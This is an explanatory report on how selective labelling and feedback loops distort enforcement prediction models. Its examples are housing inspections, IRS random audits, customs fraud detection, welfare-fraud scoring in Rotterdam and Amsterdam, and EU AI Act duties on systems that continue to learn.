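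The estimate becomes unstable when a group has few inspections. The table shows what happens if 10 of group B's 100 complaints concern true violations and inspectors choose at random which complaints to inspect. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from 10.

| Complaints inspected in group B | Weight of each violation found | Typical error in the estimate |
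|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 0 | undefined | no estimate |

With five inspections, there is a 58 per cent chance that inspectors find nothing and the estimate is zero. One find raises the estimate to 20, and two raise it to 40. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) likewise warns that small chances of selection in audit samples produce large weights and unstable corrections.

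Agencies can cap the weights to reduce this noise, but a cap biases the estimate. If the inspectorate capped the weights at 10 in the five-inspection case, the estimate would average 5 violations instead of 10, so the model would again underestimate violations in the group that inspectors had neglected. If a group had no inspections at all, weighting cannot produce an estimate for it. Software may still report a zero, which the agency should treat as a missing value.

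#### When inspectors know more than the file shows

Weights also fail when inspectors choose cases using information that the agency did not record. Suppose inspectors chose the 30 most alarming complaints in group B, partly by how the tenants sounded on the phone, and found 8 of the 10 violations. Dividing 8 by 0.3 would give an estimate of about 27 violations instead of 10. Zhang, Dai and colleagues give a similar example in *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026), using two equally common kinds of record with values of 0 and 2. The first kind has a 10 per cent chance of selection and the second 90 per cent. If the data do not distinguish them, every record gets the same weight, and the average is 1.8 instead of 1.

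This problem can reverse a model's ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) fine-tuned three models on heart tracings from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which patients would then need a procedure to restore blood flow. They ranked a patient who needed it above one who did not 74 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

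For patients who had no such test, the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as an imperfect substitute. The models scored 38 to 48 per cent on these patients, worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to doctors testing patients with normal-looking tracings only when something else, such as the patient's symptoms, worried them. Among tested patients, a normal tracing could therefore appear to signal disease.

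In a simulation, weights based on the true chance of testing, including what the doctors knew, prevented this reversal, but weights calculated from the model's inputs alone did not. An enforcement agency could get closer to those true weights by requiring inspectors to record why they picked each case, although inspectors may not always know or admit the reason.

An agency can also choose to predict something that the model's input can reveal. Schubert and colleagues trained models to detect three kinds of heart attack, and these scored 68 to 71 per cent on untested patients. By analogy, a model that reads complaints may predict broken heating, which tenants describe, better than it predicts violations of any kind, which would include wiring faults hidden behind a wall.

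#### Working with a range

If an agency cannot trust its weights, it can calculate a range. Inspectors found 3 violations among 30 complaints in group B, and the other 70 complaints could contain from 0 to 70 more, so the total is between 3 and 73. For group A, it is between 7 and 37. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker knew more than the data show. An exact estimate requires stronger assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

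Ranges this wide are little help in ranking complaints, but similar cases can narrow them. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated a lender that learned only whether accepted applicants repaid. Its decisions also changed applicants' credit scores, and it retrained its model 400 times. For each rejected applicant, the researchers used similar accepted applicants to set a range for the chance of repayment, then trained the model against the worst case in that range.

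Of the methods they tried, this method produced the model closest to the one the lender would have trained with complete data. Training only on accepted applicants did worse, and reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. A *doubly robust* estimator, which combines weights with predicted outcomes, performed badly. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that this may be because the lender accepted everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it. An inspectorate that works strictly down a ranked list has the same problem.

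The method requires an assumption about how much repayment can differ between similar people, which a lender cannot check using only the applicants it accepted. In the simulation, setting this amount wrong by up to half had almost no effect on the model's average loss. Such errors could matter more in real cases if, for instance, two similar-looking complaints came from buildings with very different landlords.

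Collecting more records in the same selective way does not solve the problem. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that someone who compares options by the plain average of selectively audited outcomes can keep choosing the worse one, no matter how many audits they do. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to calculate which additional outcomes would narrow the range most for their cost.

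### Limiting extreme predictions

*Regularisation* adds a penalty that keeps a model from making extreme predictions from little data. One simple version adds imaginary cases at the average violation rate. If inspectors examined five complaints from a group and found no violations, the group's raw rate is zero. If the average rate is 10 per cent, adding 20 imaginary inspections with 2 violations raises the group's rate to 8 per cent, so it stays in the ranking.

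FRA found that regularisation had some success against feedback loops in its simulations, whereas correcting the historical crime data alone did not seem very effective. But the strength of the penalty has to be chosen carefully, because it can also distort an accurate estimate. If a group's true rate is 30 per cent and inspectors found 6 violations in 20 visits, the same imaginary cases would pull the estimate down to 20 per cent. Regularisation reduces overreaction to chance, but it cannot distinguish real differences from chance ones.

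A penalty can also target unequal treatment directly. The change that PredPol declined to adopt after the Indianapolis study, for example, penalised the model for directing unequal amounts of patrol to different ethnic groups.

### Applying the corrections to an LLM

An agency can also use weights when fine-tuning a model, with little change to the method. Fine-tuning normally adds up the model's loss over the training examples, and the agency can multiply each example's loss by its weight before adding. Zhang and colleagues show that, with the correct weights, the average adjustment to the model is the same as with complete data. They tested this on translation models using artificially selected data and did not measure whether the translations improved.

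Large weights may be riskier for an LLM than for a model trained on tabular data. If one case file counts 20 times as much as the others, the LLM may learn its names and phrases along with its outcome. Dropping some files from heavily inspected groups, as Ensign and colleagues do with incidents, avoids this but leaves less text for training.

Complaints that nobody inspected should stay unlabelled. The agency can omit them when it trains the model to predict violations, or use their text only to teach the model how tenants write. Researchers call learning from such data *positive-unlabelled learning*, because the data contain confirmed positives and cases of unknown status. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of models that learn from users' corrections, explains that the rate at which people mark errors is not enough to work out both how common errors are and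 how likely people are to notice them. Similarly, 3 violations could mean a low violation rate or few inspections, and the inspectorate needs its inspection log to tell which.

If an LLM assigned the labels, the agency should also have people label a random sample, so that it can measure the LLM's errors and correct its totals. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) warns that these errors may be related to the outcome under study. For example, if the LLM misses signs of homelessness mainly in reports that ended in an arrest, the arrest rate among people it labels homeless will be too low, even if it makes few errors overall. The hand-labelled sample therefore has to include enough cases with each outcome.

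#### Machine-drafted reports

An agency can exclude machine-drafted reports from its fine-tuning text so that the next model doesn't learn the drafting tool's patterns. It can still use facts from those cases that staff entered or checked separately, such as the date and the charge. However, excluding the reports can skew the mix of cases. Axon limits its tool to minor incidents by default, so the agency would mostly be removing reports of minor incidents. It could give more weight to officer-written reports of minor incidents, but there won't be any if officers use the tool for every minor incident.

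Alternatively, the agency can tag each training example to show whether an officer or a model wrote it. The new model may learn to separate the two styles, and the agency can then request the officers' style when using it. Tagging keeps minor incidents in the training data, but it also keeps any false statements in the drafts. Neither method corrects for how the agency chose its cases, so reports that officers typed by hand still need weights.

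#### Facts that nobody recorded

Reweighting cannot restore facts that officers never recorded. If officers in one district rarely record why they searched a car, giving their reports more weight increases those reports' influence on the model but does not supply the missing reasons.

Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that government data are more complete for people who rely on public services. American agencies can routinely see the medical care of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes, but not of people with private insurance. A file that mentions no addiction treatment could therefore belong to someone who never needed it or to someone whose insurer paid for it. An LLM cannot determine which from the file alone, so the agency would have to ask the person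 or obtain the insurer's records.

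## Selecting some cases at random

Weights cannot correct for cases that staff had no chance of examining, and they give wrong results when the agency doesn't know how likely each case was to be examined. An agency can avoid both problems by choosing some inspections at random. Every case then has at least a small chance of inspection, however low its score, and the agency knows that chance because it ran the random selection.

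The housing inspectorate's model sent all 100 inspections to group A and missed the 10 violations in group B. The inspectorate could instead choose 20 inspections at random from all 200 complaints and use the model's ranking for the other 80. About 10 of the random inspections would go to group B, and they would find one violation on average. In any one year, there is about a one-in-three chance that they would find none. Over five years, inspectors would make about 50 random visits to group B and find about 5 violations, enough to contradict a model that estimates the group's rate at zero.

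How the agency uses the random results matters too. Suppose the police force in the urn model, with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, tosses a coin to choose the area on one day in ten, and adds every find to the urn as before. B's long-run share of patrols falls from 100 to about 68 per cent. This is still well above its 52 per cent share of crime, because most of the finds come from patrols chosen by drawing from the urn. If the force adds only the finds from coin-toss days, B gets about 52 per cent of patrols, but the estimate takes much longer to settle because the force learns from only a tenth of its patrols. It could instead keep all the finds and apply inverse-probability weights. Either way, the force has to record which patrols were random.

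### Dividing inspections between the lottery and the model

The simplest rule is to choose a fixed share of inspections at random, such as one in ten, and the rest by score. Small groups then get few random inspections. If one complaint in fifty comes from tenants of mobile homes, 500 random inspections will include only about 10 from that group. The agency can instead set a number of random inspections for each group, then weight the results when it estimates an overall rate.

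An agency can also inspect more of the cases with the least certain predictions, since those results may change the model most. But confident predictions can be wrong, so cases with confident predictions still need some chance of selection.

An agency can also select all its cases at random, giving better odds to those with higher predicted risk. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, compared this approach with the usual rule for insurers, which is to investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In their alternative, the odds of picking a claim are proportional to that prediction, so the insurer is ten times as likely to pick a claim rated at 20 per cent as one rated at 2 per cent, but it can pick either. Their simulations suggest that the usual rule can leave a model permanently wrong about which features indicate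 fraud, whereas the proportional draw leads it to the correct ones. The general conditions for this are still a conjecture. The drawback is that some highly suspicious claims go uninvestigated in every round.

### How many random inspections an agency needs

The number needed to estimate a violation rate is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. For a rate of 10 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 inspections for each group. Narrower margins quickly become expensive:

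| Violation rate | Margin of error | Random inspections per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 138 |
| 10% | 3 points | 384 |
| 10% | 1 point | 3,457 |
| 2% | 1 point | 753 |

The size of the group hardly affects these numbers unless the group is small. With only 100 complaints a year from each group, the housing inspectorate would have to inspect about 80 per group to reach a margin of 3 points. It would do better to combine smaller draws from several years. Comparisons between groups are less precise than the estimates for each group. If the inspectorate measures two groups to within 3 points each, the margin on the difference is about 4 points.

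Suppose an agency makes 10,000 inspections a year and finds violations in 30 per cent of targeted inspections and 10 per cent of random ones. Measuring the violation rate in each of four groups to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,540 random inspections. If these replace targeted ones, the agency finds about 310 fewer violations, a tenth of its usual total. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the agency would drop the targeted inspections at the bottom of its list, where it finds the fewest violations.

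An agency that does 1,000 inspections a year could not spare enough of them for this, but it could still choose a smaller number of cases at random. It takes far fewer inspections to keep a model from permanently directing inspections away from a group than to measure that group's violation rate precisely.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns under its National Research Program (NRP), which began with returns for 2001. It traditionally sorted returns into groups by features such as income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then picked returns at random from each group. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only a few issues.

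The IRS uses the results of its random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. It also uses them to train some of the models used to choose ordinary audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model, the Discriminant Function System, which scores returns by the likelihood that an audit would change the tax due. The IRS trains it only on the random audits, so the usual feedback loop cannot form.

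Random audits also let researchers estimate what would happen under a different selection rule. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the disparity. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4.

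To find out why, they used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. A model built to find people who had claimed too much in refundable credits selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while one built to find the largest total of unpaid tax selected them at a lower rate. The largest amounts came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Ordinary audits could not have supported this comparison because of selective labels.

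Elzayn and colleagues therefore attribute much of the disparity among EITC claimants to the IRS's decision to prioritise overclaimed credits, not to a feedback loop. Random selection would not have removed that disparity. Even a model trained on representative data will concentrate on one group if the agency trains it to predict an offence that is more common in that group. Audits selected using the alternative target would find more unpaid tax, but each would cost more because business income is harder to check.

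#### A smaller sample, partly chosen by AI

The IRS has cut its random audits sharply. The numbers below come from *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Tax year | Approximate NRP sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
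| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The 2019 sample was larger because the IRS tested a new method alongside the old one. Machine-learning models now score each return for risk, and the IRS draws two samples. To draw the first sample of 1,500 returns, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then selects at random within each group, so every return has a chance of being selected. The second sample consists of 2,500 returns likely to produce a large change in tax. The IRS used only the first sample for 2020, then both for 2021. It dropped the old method before it had evaluated the new one.

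The new design still selects returns at random, but only 1,500 a year. At that rate, the IRS would need 48 years to collect as many random audits as Elzayn and colleagues used. The NRP once included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year and now includes fewer than 500. For an error rate of 10 per cent, a simple random sample of 2,500 has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and a sample of 500 has one of about 2.6. The smaller sample may be adequate for EITC claimants as a whole, but not for comparing many groups of them.

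GAO reported that the IRS was exploring ways to fill the gaps by combining random and ordinary audits in its tax gap estimates. This could make the estimates more precise if the IRS can correct for how it chose the ordinary audits. But if the IRS trained its scoring models on the ordinary audits or the second sample without such a correction, it could create the feedback loop that the older design avoided.

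According to GAO's record of its progress, the IRS had documented by August 2025 how its sampling models worked and when to update them. The agency had paused work on a procedure for validating the models because of other priorities. It had a plan for evaluating the new design but had not finished documenting it. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, September 2026) reported that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

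The IRS also has fewer people to do audits of any kind. Its examination and collection staff fell by about 36 per cent between the 2024 fiscal year and January 2026, according to the inspector general's figures reported by CFO Brew, a news site for finance executives. New audits of individuals fell by 30 per cent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Cuts like these make random audits harder to defend, because the audits take up staff time immediately but their benefit comes years later.

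Even a well-designed random sample misses errors that auditors fail to notice. The IRS adjusts for this with a statistical method that raises its estimate of the tax lost each year through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. The adjustment accounts for nearly half of the higher figure, and GAO found that the IRS had not analysed what caused the undetected errors.

### Raising revenue and measuring error together

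Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate how much tax people underreport. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for every return in the pool. Each year, a simulated tax agency chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, received the results a year later and retrained its model. It chose entirely at random for the first two years because it had no results yet. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

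Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It draws a bin by lot, with better odds for bins with higher predictions.
4. It picks a return from that bin, giving each the same chance.

The agency can adjust the odds to favour revenue or precision, and can guarantee each bin a minimum chance of selection. Since it knows every return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to estimate the average underreported tax for all taxpayers. The table compares this method with three simpler ones. Bias is the average error in this estimate, and spread is how much the estimate varied between runs.

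| Selection method | Revenue found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions with a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

A fully random programme would be very expensive, but selecting only some cases at random cost about 5 per cent of revenue, a difference within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because government estimates often have to be unbiased, but in a single run its estimate could easily be further from the truth than the biased ones. Selecting the cases with the highest predictions plus a random share gave the smallest typical error, roughly 10 per cent when bias and spread are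 combined. For an agency worried about feedback, the choice of method depends partly on how long it can wait, because averaging over several years reduces spread but may not reduce bias.

Giving priority to uncertain returns led to more audits of people with high incomes than pure targeting did, but it did not find more revenue. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, perhaps because it had fewer examples or because auditors struggle to measure misreporting at that level. Extra audits will not remove uncertainty caused by that difficulty in measurement.

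The purely targeted method may have done well because its pool was unusually varied. The IRS had drawn those returns at random, and their mix changed each year, so the model kept being trained on new kinds of cases. Henderson and colleagues warn that other settings may need more deliberate exploration. They wrote that the IRS was incorporating results from this and related research into its audit selection.

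### Customs checks that keep up with new fraud

Customs data provide a harder test because fraud changes as importers, products and trade routes change. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used records from three African countries that had inspected almost all their imports. This let the researchers simulate a more selective customs office by hiding the results of inspections it would not have made. The simulated office reduced its inspections to 10 per cent of imports and retrained its model every week.

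They compared using the model to choose every inspection with using it to choose 90 per cent and choosing the other 10 per cent at random. The table gives revenue as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have collected, averaged over 13 weeks.

| Country | All targeted | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

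The random checks brought in little money directly, perhaps 1 per cent of revenue. In country T, they helped mainly by adding new kinds of fraud to the model's training data. The source of one group of goods there had shifted within a few years from two countries to a third. More elaborate methods that selected uncertain and varied shipments raised the figure for country T only to about 57.6 per cent, so random selection alone provided nearly all the benefit.

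A follow-up study found that the best share of cases to select at random varies by country. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, added a fourth country, used a different targeting model and tried random shares from zero to 100 per cent. The best share was 20 per cent in country C, 10 per cent in country T and zero in countries M and N, where trade patterns changed less. In the last six months of country T's data, full targeting achieved 9.6 per cent of the best possible hit rate, fully random selection achieved 10.0 per cent and the best mix achieved 44.7 per cent.

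Mai and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the random share as trade patterns and the model's hit rate change. Among goods from new importers in country T, it secured 13.2 per cent of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1 per cent for full targeting. But in country M it reached 87.0 per cent of the best possible hit rate in the last six months, while full targeting reached 96.4 per cent. Random selection helps a model keep up with changes in trade, so where trade is stable it lowers the hit rate without much benefit. A real customs office would find it hard to know in advance whether its country's trade would stay stable.

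These simulations assume that importers do not respond to the inspection policy. In practice, some try to work out which shipments a model ignores. Kim and colleagues give this as another reason to select some shipments at random, since a smuggler then cannot be sure that any shipment is safe from inspection. Many customs offices already choose some of their checks at random. A presentation on Korea's customs service published by APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, lists random selection alongside AI and fixed rules.

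### Objections to chance selection

The most practical objection to random checks is that they find fewer offences than targeted ones. The customs results show that this can be true in the short run, and also in the long run if conditions are stable. When patterns of offending change, however, targeted checks may depend on continued random checks. An agency can start by selecting a small share of cases at random and increase it if these checks keep finding offences that the model had rated unlikely.

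A more serious objection is that random audits can harm people who have done nothing suspicious. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and that it can make them less compliant later. For people on low incomes the harm can be immediate because, as Elzayn and colleagues point out, the IRS usually withholds their refund during the audit. They may lose the refund if they don't answer the audit letter.

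Targeted audits also fall on many innocent people. In the tax simulation, more than a third of audits chosen purely by predicted revenue found almost nothing, compared with about half of random ones. Random selection therefore adds a smaller burden than it first appears to, and it spreads that burden more widely than a model that repeatedly selects the same group. An agency can reduce the burden further by keeping the sample small, paying refunds while a random audit is under way and telling people that it chose them by chance. It should not shorten the checks so much that they miss the offences it wants to measure.

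#### Stopping people by lot

The argument for random selection is much weaker for stopping and searching people. Taxpayers and shippers have a duty to declare, and the agency has a list of returns or shipments to sample from. Someone walking down a street has made no declaration, and a stop immediately restricts their freedom.

American law reflects this difference. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police could not stop a driver just to check a licence and registration without reasonable suspicion, though it did not rule out checkpoints that question all traffic. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it rejected checkpoints set up mainly to find drugs. A police force that stopped people at random to improve its crime data would probably face the same objection. For workplaces, by contrast, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) required safety inspectors to get a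 warrant if the owner refused entry, but allowed the warrant to be based on a neutral inspection plan instead of suspicion of that business. The rules differ in other countries, so an agency needs local legal advice before it selects cases at random.

A police force can still choose places at random without choosing people at random. It could send some patrols to randomly selected map squares, where officers would need the usual grounds for any stop. The records would then show what patrols find in places that no model picked. They would still reflect the officers' own bias, because officers would decide whom to stop. The force could also fully investigate a random sample of reported burglaries. This would provide outcomes for cases that a model had rated as hard to solve, without subjecting anyone to a random search.

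### Checking files that an LLM ranked low

When an LLM ranks complaints or tips, staff may never open the lowest-ranked files. The agency can send a random sample of these files to human reviewers. The reviewers should not see the LLM's score, summary or labels, because the hiring experiments showed that people can adopt a system's moderate biases without noticing. The agency should also mix in some high-ranked files. Otherwise reviewers will know that every file had a low score and may read them less carefully.

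Suppose an LLM ranks 10,000 complaints, and staff investigate the top 1,000 and find that 300 need action. The agency then draws 400 of the remaining 9,000 at random. Reviewers, then inspectors, check these and find that 8, or 2 per cent, needed action. This suggests that the ranking missed about 180 cases among the 9,000, though the true number could plausibly be from 90 to 350. If 180 is right, the ranking caught 300 of 480 cases, or fewer than two-thirds. Even if the sample had contained no cases that needed action, the ranking could still have missed up to about 70.

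If a tenant forgot to mention faulty wiring, the reviewer and the LLM may both give the complaint a low priority. The agency should therefore inspect at least some of the sampled homes even when the reviewer sees no cause for concern. Inspections cost more than a second reading, but they are the only part of the exercise that can reveal problems missing from the text.

The agency can add some of these results to the LLM's next round of fine-tuning, weighted to reflect how it selected the cases. It should keep the rest for testing, because a model's performance on files it has trained on is a poor guide to how well it will rank new ones.

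## Independent audits and legal duties

An agency that tests its own system has reasons to accept a reassuring result, since it may have paid a lot for the system or defended it in public. An independent audit is done by someone outside the team that built or uses the system, such as an inspector general, a regulator or a newsroom. The auditor's ability to detect a feedback loop depends mostly on what the agency recorded and is willing to hand over.

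### What an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor visits a housing inspectorate in 2026 and finds that 70 per cent of inspections go to a district with half of the city's violations. This is a disparity at one moment. The model may have picked it up from old records in 2022 and kept it at 70 per cent ever since. Alternatively, the district's share may have started at 55 per cent and risen with every retraining, which would suggest a feedback loop. To distinguish these histories, the auditor needs evidence from several years:

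| Evidence | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Training data and settings for each version of the model | Whether the disparity grew from one version to the next |
| A log of why staff examined each case | Which records a model influenced |
| AI first drafts, kept beside the signed reports | How much of a model's wording entered the records |
| Results from a random sample of cases in each period | Whether the true violation rate also changed |

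With this evidence, the auditor can run the tests described earlier, including retraining the model without the records it influenced. For a fine-tuned LLM, the auditor also needs the original model, which its supplier may have withdrawn by then.

Vendors often refuse auditors access to their software, saying it is a trade secret. The Markup could study millions of PredPol's predictions only because the company had left them on an unsecured server. Agencies also have good reasons to protect case files, which may name victims, informants or people who were never charged. An auditor can partly address both problems by signing a confidentiality agreement and working on the agency's premises, or by writing code for the agency's staff to run and receiving only the totals.

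Missing logs are harder to deal with, because no court order or confidentiality agreement will recover a reason that nobody recorded. An agency therefore has to plan for an audit before it starts using the system.

### Audits in Los Angeles, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

In March 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department, who reports to a civilian commission, published a review of the department's data-driven policing. It covered PredPol and Operation LASER, a programme that chose areas for extra patrols and listed "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. The commission wanted to know how the department chose these people and places, and whether the programmes worked.

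The inspector general found that police divisions chose and documented chronic offenders inconsistently. About 44 per cent of those listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun offence. The data on how long officers spent in PredPol's predicted squares were too inconsistent to show whether the software reduced crime.

The list could have reinforced itself. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork in the department, reported in 2017 that each recent police contact added a point to a person's score. Officers looked out for people with high scores, so a stop that resulted from the score could raise it further. The score came from a fixed formula rather than a trained model, but the circularity is much the same. The inspector general did not measure how much this feedback contributed to anyone's score.

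The department had suspended the list in 2018, before the review came out, and it ended Operation LASER a month after the review. It dropped PredPol in April 2020, and the police chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget. The review probably contributed to these decisions, but so did years of campaigning by local activists.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year for their risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency later turned away, investigated the model with *WIRED* and published the results in 2023. The reporters obtained the code and the model file through freedom-of-information requests. They found the training data in other files the city had released, apparently without realising the data was there.

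Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective impressions. The reporters ran records through it and changed individual characteristics to see how this affected the scores. Women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch tended to receive higher scores. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after criticism from the city's own court of audit.

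Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described the attempt in 2025. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, leaving out gender and nationality. In early tests, it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city then reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap.

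In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers did without finding more cases that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it. One possible explanation for the reversal is that the applicants in the trial differed from the people the city had investigated in the past. A model reweighted to remove bias in past records may still be biased on new applications.

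None of these audits measured a feedback loop. The Rotterdam reporters had one version of a model and its training data, so they could find a disparity but not show whether it was growing. The Amsterdam evidence covers several versions and a live trial, but the city never retrained Smart Check on the trial's results. The Los Angeles inspector general had inside access for long enough, but the department had not kept the records needed to measure a loop.

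### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These duties fall mainly on the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name. An agency that uses a system is its *deployer*, and an agency that builds and uses its own system is both provider and deployer.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the enforcement systems that are high-risk. It includes tools that police use to assess a person's risk of offending or to profile people during an investigation, as well as some systems for migration, border control and public benefits. It does not include forecasts that only rank places. Recital 59, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also excludes systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the law-enforcement category. Software that ranks map squares for patrols,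 or tax returns for ordinary audits, could therefore create a runaway feedback loop without coming under the high-risk rules.

The EU AI Act deals with feedback loops in two places. The more direct rule is Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Providers must design these systems to remove the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, or reduce that risk as much as they can, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

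Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, particularly where outputs influence future inputs. A related provision requires measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) contrasts Article 10, which covers bias in the data that goes into a system, with Article 15(4), which is meant to keep biased output from going back in. Deman also criticises phrases such as "as far as possible", which leave providers to guess how much they have to do.

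*Recital 67* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the reasoning behind these rules. It describes biases that tend to "gradually increase" and so amplify existing discrimination. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duty by itself.

#### When the rules apply

Neither rule applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The dates that matter most to an enforcement agency are:

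| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on some predictions of individual offending |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive personal data to look for bias |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 10 and 15 and the other main duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the Act before 2030 only if its design later changes significantly. A police force could therefore use an old model for almost three more years without meeting the rules on feedback loops. It is unclear whether fine-tuning the model on another year of records would count as a significant design change. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, applies the 2030 deadline to all AI systems intended for public authorities, but the official text limits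 it to high-risk ones.

#### Whether periodic fine-tuning counts as continuing to learn

Suppose a police force fine-tunes an LLM every January on the previous year's case files and uses it to assess suspects. The model's parameters stay fixed between updates. Lawyers could disagree about whether this system "continues to learn" and so falls under Article 15(4).

On a narrow reading, Article 15(4) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act does not cover an annual model update that staff prepare, test and approve, because such an update is not really automatic. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, take the article to cover online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports this reading, because it describes systems that continue to learn as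 "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

Even under the narrow reading, the police force must still address loops. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15(1) requires every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, and a loop can reduce the accuracy of even a model that never changes. Article 10 should also apply to each January's case files, because they are training data.

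Article 15(4) can be read more broadly because it refers to AI systems rather than models. The system here arguably includes the yearly process that uses case files to produce a new version, so over five years it has learned from its own results five times. The article does not specify how often a system must learn for the rule to apply. A narrow reading would also let a provider avoid the rule by collecting updates for a month and having an employee apply them manually, although the effect on the people concerned would be almost the same.

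The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, although the text gives more support to the narrow one. The argument for the broader reading is strongest if software retrains the model on a schedule and nobody reviews the result. An agency planning for 2027 would be sensible to assume that Article 15(4) applies, since Article 10 already requires much of the same work.

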